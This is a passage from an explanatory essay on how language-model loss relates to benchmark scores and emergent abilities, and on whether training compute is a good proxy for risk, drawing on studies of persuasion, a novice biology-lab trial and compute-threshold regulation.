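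Learning mechanics might also replace the variables. Simon and colleagues mention the Reynolds number, which engineers calculate from a pipe's diameter and a fluid's speed, density and viscosity. It determines whether the flow is smooth or turbulent, and none of those four quantities does so alone. N and D might be more like diameter and speed than like the Reynolds number. Many theorists already think of a real network as a rough approximation to an infinitely wide and deep one, which would make width and depth more basic than N.

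Even a complete theory of the exponents might not explain what language models can do. The random-feature model does not learn its features, yet its loss follows a scaling law. The Transformers trained on random walks also have regular scaling curves, though they learn only a list of neighbours.

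## Why lower loss does not predict benchmark scores well

Most people who use a language model want it to add numbers correctly, write working code or answer exam questions, and don't care about its loss. Developers test these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Models with lower losses generally get higher scores, but the relation is much less regular than a scaling law. The loss is an average over every token in a text, whereas a benchmark score depends on a small part of what the model predicts.

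### Answers that must be entirely right

Suppose the answer to a question is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gives each correct token probability p, it produces the whole answer with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability of each token (p) | Loss per token (nats) | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
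| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.70 lowers the loss on these tokens by 0.34 nats and lifts the success rate from 0.1 to 3 per cent. Raising p from 0.70 to 0.95 lowers the loss slightly less, by 0.31 nats, but lifts the success rate from 3 to 60 per cent. Someone tracking the score on a hundred questions would hardly notice the first improvement, but the second would look like a breakthrough.

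In this example the loss still determines the score, because the success rate on an answer of ℓ tokens with an average loss of L is e^(−ℓL). But the relationship between loss and score depends on the length of the answer. With 30 tokens, a p of 0.95 gives a success rate of 21 per cent. In addition, L here is the loss on the answer, whereas scaling laws usually describe the loss on general text.

### Skills that few tokens require

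Suppose a model needs to multiply numbers to predict one token in every 10,000. Before it learns how, it gives the right token a probability of 1/150, and afterwards 9/10. Its loss on these tokens falls by ln(0.9 × 150), or 4.9 nats, but its average loss over all tokens falls by only about 0.0005 nats. With Epoch AI's constants, about 2 per cent more compute would lower Chinchilla's predicted loss by the same amount.

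A model's score on a multiplication test might rise from almost nothing to 90 per cent while its average loss falls by only 0.0005 nats, which is too little to see in a loss curve. A model can also lower its average loss by 0.05 nats, a hundred times as much, through small gains on common words and still be unable to multiply. A smooth average can therefore hide abrupt changes, which is also an assumption of the quanta model.

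### The part of an answer that accuracy depends on

Even the loss on the answer itself can mislead. To produce the right answer to a multiple-choice question, a model has to respond with one of the options, pick the right option and word it exactly as the answer key does. The probability of the exact answer is the product of three probabilities, so its loss is a sum:

loss = −log₂ P(any option) − log₂ P(right option, given any option) − log₂ P(exact wording, given the right option)

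If the probabilities are 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, the loss on the answer is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 bits. Suppose further training only makes the model respond with an option more often, raising the first probability to 1/2. The loss then falls by a third, to 4 bits, but accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability.

Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated these terms for the exam questions in MMLU. They began with an untrained model that gives every token in a vocabulary of about 39,000 the same probability. The correct answers took about 135 bits on average to encode, of which 95.5 came from the format (responding with any option at all) and 40.0 from the choice. The wording added no bits because the test accepts only one wording of each option.

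Guessing evenly among four options would give a loss of only 2 bits. This model's loss on the choice is 40 bits because each extra token in an option adds 15 bits, so the model gives the shortest option a much higher probability than the others. Enlarging the vocabulary to about a million tokens added 27.8 bits of loss, 20.0 of them in the format term, while accuracy stayed at chance.

Untrained models are an extreme case, so the same paper also examines 49 trained models with various tokenizers. Each model answered the questions in four benchmarks once with the letter of an option and once with its text. The format term accounted for more than half of the difference in loss between tokenizers in every case, although the estimate for one benchmark was too uncertain to rule out a share below half. With text answers, the choice between options accounted for between 0.03 and 0.46 bits of a 1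 bit per byte difference in loss. The results for letter answers are less informative because no model did better than chance on them.

### Eighty-five tokenizers

If the choice is a small part of the difference in loss, loss should predict scores poorly. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested this on 85 models that shared the same 24-layer design but each had its own tokenizer. A different researcher had trained them all on the same documents in the same order. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured each model's loss in bits per byte on the benchmark's text, including the correct answers. If lower loss meant higher scores, the correlations between loss and score would be strongly negative.

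| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation between loss and score |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | +0.02 |
| MBPP | Short programming tasks | −0.22 |
| HumanEval | Programming tasks | −0.28 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | −0.30 |

Even the strongest of these correlations explains less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Noise is part of the reason, because the scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs. At the lower end of that range, noise would reduce even a perfect relation to a correlation of about −0.55. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because BLiMP had the least noisy scores and the weakest correlation.

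Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a loss cannot ignore wording if it is a strictly proper score on the exact text. A score is strictly proper if only the true probabilities get the best expected result. Suppose the right answer to a sum can be written "12" or "twelve". One model gives these probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and another gives 0.2 and 0.6. Both models give the right answer a total probability of 0.8, so a score that ignores wording has to treat them equally. But if the first model's probabilities are the true ones, a strictly proper score has to rank it higher.

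A score can still be strictly proper for the choice alone, as the middle term of the sum above is. But that term does not score the exact text, which is what language models are trained to predict.

These results concern models that have different tokenizers but are nearly the same in scale. When models grow, the format, choice and wording terms may all improve together, so the total may track accuracy much better. Schaeffer and Koyejo themselves cite evidence that the probability of reference answers tracks scores on generated answers as training is scaled up. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) go further in *Small-Scale Experiments*, relying on a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that found that models with equal loss have equal capabilities when trained on the same data, even if their tokenizers differ.

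The two findings about tokenizers are hard to reconcile fully, but the range of model quality probably matters. As with the unigram-normalized loss, a relation that is clear across models of very different quality can disappear among models of nearly equal quality.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP.

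In another test, models must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training task caused the failure, but Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar design at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A straight extrapolation from the smaller models would have predicted continued failure.

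The fivefold difference between GPT-3 and LaMDA shows that arithmetic ability doesn't emerge at a single compute threshold. Wei and colleagues didn't expect it to, writing that the threshold could change with data quality and that no single measure captures everything about scale.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) summarize their experiments in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*. The arithmetic scores of GPT models jumped when Schaeffer and his colleagues counted only completely correct answers, but the jump disappeared when they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. The last two columns of the first table above differ in the same way. Schaeffer and his colleagues also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable metric.

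Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They found that the loss on six of their tasks improved while the scores were still near chance, and they agreed that exact matching could disguise gradual progress. But many of their examples were classification tasks, which don't require the model to get a long string entirely right. They also pointed out that they couldn't predict from a smooth loss at what scale the score would rise.

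Accuracy on a classification task is still an all-or-nothing measure of each answer. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.20 to 0.38 while a wrong one falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the answer remains wrong. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, therefore tried two continuous measures on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of questions in Chinese. They used the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. An even guess among four options scores 0.75, and a perfect answer scores 0.

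When both measures were plotted against pretraining loss instead of model size, they stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, as accuracy did. Changing the metric therefore didn't remove the threshold.

This is good evidence against the claim that sudden abilities are always an artifact of the metric. It also supports using loss as a variable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that several studies, including the one just described, found that models with the same loss tend to get the same scores even if they differ in size (N) or amount of training text (D). But the loss at which an ability appears depends on the tokenizer and the test text, so a threshold measured on one laboratory's models can't be applied to another's.

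Other experiments suggest that neither loss nor size fully captures changes in what a network can do. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks that learned addition from different random starting values. Their results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. Networks of the same size can therefore succeed in one run and fail in another.

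*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a small theoretical example, a retrieval task that a Transformer can solve only if it has enough layers for the task's difficulty. A network with too few layers fails under any scoring method. Success therefore depends on the number of layers, and a wide, shallow network could have more parameters than a deeper one and still fail.

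The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Whether a continuous metric is better also depends on the purpose. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that we have to ask what a score implies about mastery of the task. A model that gets nine out of ten digits right is closer to adding correctly than one that gets five, but neither is accurate enough for bookkeeping.

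### Predicting scores from small models

If a smooth curve connects loss to scores, researchers should be able to predict a large model's score before training it. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They first predicted the loss with a version of the Chinchilla formula, then converted it into the share of wrong answers:

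error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are fitted constants. If ε and k are 1 and γ is the length of the answer, the formula reduces to the rule for answers that must be entirely right.

The formula was used to predict the average error of the largest models on 17 benchmarks, with 20 times less compute than it took to train those models. The predictions were off by 0.05, 0.14 and 2.94 per cent of the true error for the three training collections. Predictions for single benchmarks were off by 2 to 82 per cent. Averaging presumably helped because some scores were higher than predicted and others lower.

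The average was also fragile. Leaving one model with 1.4 billion parameters out of the fit raised the smallest of the three errors from 0.05 to 10.64 per cent. Gadre and colleagues had also picked the 17 benchmarks from a set of 46 because a model with only 154 million parameters already scored at least 10 points above chance on them. The method was therefore barely tested on abilities that appear only in larger models.

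In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict individual scores, which is harder. They trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the accuracy of two much larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The small models together used less than 1 per cent of the large models' compute.

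The method first fits the Chinchilla formula to the loss on the correct answers to each benchmark, in bits per byte, and then fits an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy. On four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the predictions for both large models were within 2 percentage points of their actual accuracy. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. Predicting accuracy directly from N and D gave average errors above 30 points.

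The method did worst on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, where its prediction was off by about 17 per cent of the true accuracy. It tended to do badly on benchmarks where a small model's results fluctuated near the end of training, so researchers can get some warning of a bad prediction.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account. It worked better on some benchmarks, but on MMLU the error rose from about 1 per cent to between 18 and 20 per cent, even though accuracy also depends on the choice between options. The total loss on an answer may be easier to extrapolate, although only part of it affects accuracy. This fits the idea that format and choice improve together when only scale changes.

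Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined all 46 benchmarks in the data from Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, had scores that follow a straight line once the loss is suitably transformed. On the other 28, scores either got worse with lower loss, rose and fell, fluctuated too much, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

This percentage comes from one set of benchmarks and fairly small models, so it isn't the share of all abilities that can be predicted. It also depends on what counts as predictable. The researchers counted benchmarks with an S-shaped curve as irregular, but Bhagia and colleagues used such a curve to make their predictions.

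Their comparison of training corpora raises a more serious problem for using loss as a variable. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of a scene, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text. When they measured loss on computer code instead, models trained on one collection appeared to do much better at the same loss. On a test of questions about conversations, switching from web text to code reversed which collection looked better. If the result depends on which text is used to measure loss, knowing a model's loss doesn't make its training data irrelevant to predicting its score.

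How well loss predicts benchmark scores also depends on details of the test. Accuracy on a common-sense benchmark rose steadily in one team's experiments but rose and fell in another's, where the questions had a different number of options. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions showed no trend among models with similar losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses.

### Can anyone refute the claim about abilities?

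Rushing and Gomez-Lavin draw a philosophical conclusion from the gap between loss and ability. They distinguish two claims about scale. The weak scaling hypothesis holds that loss falls as a power law in compute. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls.

On their account, the weak hypothesis is falsifiable, because the loss could stop falling, but it is uninteresting unless loss is related to ability. The strong hypothesis is interesting, but it isn't falsifiable in its current form because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when, so a defender can always expect an ability missing from one model to appear in the next.

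They add that nobody knows which tests measure a machine's abilities, though they don't infer that models lack abilities. Human intelligence tests work partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on others, and this may not be true of language models.

The weak hypothesis is harder to refute than they suggest. The Chinchilla formula includes a floor, E, so a curve that flattens may only lead to a higher fitted value of E. They also expect the exponent to lie between 0.1 and 0.35, but Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.050 for compute. A law is falsifiable only once someone has fixed its variables, its constants and the range where it should hold.

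The successful predictions show that claims about ability can also be exact. Bhagia and colleagues predicted specific scores for specific models, so the results could prove the predictions wrong, as they did on ARC-Challenge. The threshold that Du and colleagues found is also testable, because a comparable model with a higher loss that did well on MMLU would count against it. A hypothesis about ability becomes hard to test when it includes unpredictability, not because it is about ability.

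But these predictions don't cover the abilities that the strong hypothesis is about. Bhagia and colleagues had their models compare the text of the answer options because small models can do this. Answering with a letter only works once a model has several billion parameters. They found accuracy in that format harder to extrapolate from their small models and left it mostly for future work.

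## From training compute to capabilities that carry risk

Benchmark scores only approximate what people can do with a model outside a test. Several laws nevertheless use training compute, C, to identify models that might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this use of C in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They reason that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

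Correlations weaken quickly along such a chain. Suppose each of the three correlations is 0.8, the relations are linear and each variable affects only the next one. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8³, or 0.51, and compute accounts for only 26 per cent of the variation in risk. Even this is optimistic if developers can raise a model's capabilities without changing its loss.

### A stronger model from less compute

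Until GPT-5, training compute rose about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models. Another such step would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less compute in its final training run than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the exact figures are uncertain. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

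The scaling laws for loss describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. For GPT-5, OpenAI concentrated on post-training, which is everything a developer does to the model after pretraining. Much of this is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, a program checks the results, and the training algorithm makes the steps in successful attempts more likely.

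Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers while making its pretraining loss worse, because that loss measures how well the model predicts what people write, including their mistakes. Suppose that 60 per cent of the web pages that answer a question get it right and the other 40 per cent all make the same mistake. The best possible predictor of these pages gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, and its average loss on the answer is 0.67 nats. If reinforcement learning raises that probability to 0.99, the model almost always answers correctly, but its loss on the web pages rises to 1.85 nats.

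A model can also do better if it computes more each time someone uses it. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A model of Chinchilla's size needs about 140 billion operations per token, so writing 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000 raises the compute per answer from 1.4 × 10¹⁴ to 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Developers can also have a model try several times and keep the best result. If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, and a program can recognize a correct solution, ten attempts will yield a correct solution 97 per cent of the time. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so C and L stay the same.

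Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training techniques cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance tenfold, but calls this a rough figure that is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark. For example, it compares a budget of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training with one of $20 million and $2 million that achieves the same result. In the larger budget, tripling the pretraining would nearly triple total training compute, C, while tripling the post-training would raise it by only 2 per cent. Epoch AI thinks that tripling the post-training had become at least as useful as tripling the pretraining.

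It expected this situation to be temporary. Post-training was growing so fast that tripling it would soon cost nearly as much as tripling the whole budget, and C would then reflect post-training better. The comparison also depends on what C includes. If one counts OpenAI's experiments as well as the final run, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working, either. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow related compute to benchmark scores for eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and improved on it by at least as much as that trend predicted. Yet Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Both can be true,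 because compute predicts scores much better among models trained with the same method than between methods.

### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is harder to test than coding, because the result is a change in someone else's opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured it in three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which had instructions to persuade them to adopt a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

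The models' training compute spanned more than four orders of magnitude. Hackenburg and colleagues call it "effective" compute, but for nearly all the open models it is exactly 6ND, with no correction for better methods. For the closed models, they used outside estimates.

A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in persuasion (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13). The gain was 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way. Among models that commercial developers had post-trained in their own ways, it was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85), so compute had no clear effect in that group.

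Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o show why. They supposedly had the same pretraining compute, but the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, whose estimated compute was 5.5 and 12 times as large, respectively.

The gain of 1.59 points per tenfold increase can serve as an exchange rate between compute and other ways to make a model more persuasive:

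| Change | Gain (percentage points) | Increase in compute with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 | 2-fold |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28-fold |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 | 29-fold |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 160-fold |

These equivalents are very uncertain. Given the interval for the exchange rate alone, the figure in the last row could be anywhere from 44-fold to about 1,900-fold. Still, the instruction to use facts, which required no training, had a larger effect than a tenfold increase in compute.

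A reward model scores another model's output. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, which used an estimated 51 times as much training compute.

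The researchers conclude that people with little compute could build highly persuasive systems. But their reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model's C leaves out most of the compute behind the system's replies. A smaller reward model might work as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than compute did among the commercial models. It explained 75 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect among these models and 44 per cent across all experimental conditions. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy was probably a side effect of making so many claims.

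*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the persuasive effect remained after a month for the version of GPT-4o they followed up. But they paid their participants, and they doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI. How much a persuasive model changes public opinion therefore depends on how many people talk to it and for how long, which its training compute doesn't determine.

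### From written answers to laboratory work

Biology allows a more direct comparison between test scores and practical results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, GPT-4.5 and, from August 2025, GPT-5. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

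The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) managed this. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Hong and colleagues chose these models because they had done well on written tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), o3 scored highest of the models compared on 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, and all of them beat the average human score of 40 per cent. But on another written test, with 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model, including o3, scored below the median expert's 42 per cent.

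Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between tests and laboratory work. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone wouldn't have closed the gap.

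Some of the trial's results favoured the group with AI. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they finished about six days earlier. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step with AI than without it. An unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

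So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main outcome. The team had expected 18.8 per cent to succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting AI doubling it.

The results also apply only to models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as a worst case. Participants could switch freely between models, so the trial can't show whether models with more training compute helped more. The trial does show that a high score on a written test is weak evidence of what a novice can do with the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes its own virology test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

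### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these weaknesses. They want regulators to use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely. Tests of those models' capabilities would then determine what precautions each one needs. Such a filter doesn't have to rank models by risk. If it excludes 90 models out of 100 and all the dangerous ones are among the remaining ten, it has worked, even if compute can't show which of those ten are dangerous.

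They argue that compute has advantages as a first filter that better measures of risk lack. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and companies that rent out computers can check it without seeing the model. A developer using a given method also can't easily reduce compute without making the model worse, whereas it might deliberately lower a benchmark score.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Two models can have the same training compute, C, even if one is much less dangerous because only it has had safety training. C also excludes the compute a model uses when it answers, and any search tools or other models that work with it. Hooker therefore argues that risk is a property of whole systems, not single models.

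Some of the evidence offered against compute is actually evidence against parameter count. Hooker points out that Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. The smaller model has about a twenty-second of Falcon's parameters, but it used about a fifth of Falcon's compute because it was trained on far more text. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) similarly compares two models that pick out objects in photographs. One with 170 million parameters scores 81.7, and one with 3 billion scores 73.4. A small specialized model can therefore beat a large general one at a particular task, which is a problem for any filter if the task is dangerous.

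The two sides disagree most about how fast the relationship is changing. In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected any change to be gradual. They thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of compute, and recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the total. GPT-5 weakens the case for ignoring post-training, because it shows that a stage that uses 1 per cent of the compute can produce much more than 1 per cent of the improvement. It doesn't refute their prediction, though, since a generation is a hundredfold increase in compute, and a tenfold reduction is only half of that on a logarithmic scale.

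More recent work mostly takes the same positions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's criticism and adds that a developer can train a small model on a large model's outputs and get comparable capabilities with much less compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that compute is a crude measure but defends it as a way to avoid testing models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

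The filter also becomes less selective over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a percentile of each year's models and combine compute with other measures. A percentile would keep the filter selective, but it measures a model's rank among that year's models, which would fall each year even if the model's capabilities stayed the same.

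### What a better variable would have to measure

For a particular kind of harm, such as a successful cyberattack, one can write the extra harm from an AI system roughly as

number of attempts × (p₁ − p₀) × harm per success

where p₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the system's help and p₀ is the chance without it. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to cause harm, and the harm per success depends on how well society can defend itself. Neither is a property of the model. Even the formula is too simple, because an AI system might lead more people to try, or might help defenders as well.

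A variable for AI systems could at best capture p₁ − p₀. In the laboratory trial, this difference was −1.4 percentage points for the three core tasks together and +13.5 points for growing cells. To predict it in general, a variable would have to change when post-training or longer reasoning makes a system more capable. It would have to cover the whole system, so that the small Llama with a GPT-4o reward model was not treated as a small Llama alone. It would also have to specify the user, because an expert can correct mistakes that a novice would follow.

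The screening-off test requires that two systems with the same value give the same user the same amount of help, whatever their compute, architecture or training method. A single number probably can't meet this requirement for every kind of harm, because the order of the models depends on the task. GPT-4.5 was more persuasive than the older GPT-4o, but it was reportedly worse at coding than a smaller model. A separate value for each task would be more accurate, though nobody could list every dangerous task in advance.

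Such a variable would also be slow and expensive to measure. Hong and colleagues needed a laboratory, 153 volunteers and eight weeks to get an imprecise estimate for one set of tasks, and they could begin only after developers had built the models. By contrast, a developer can calculate C before training starts.
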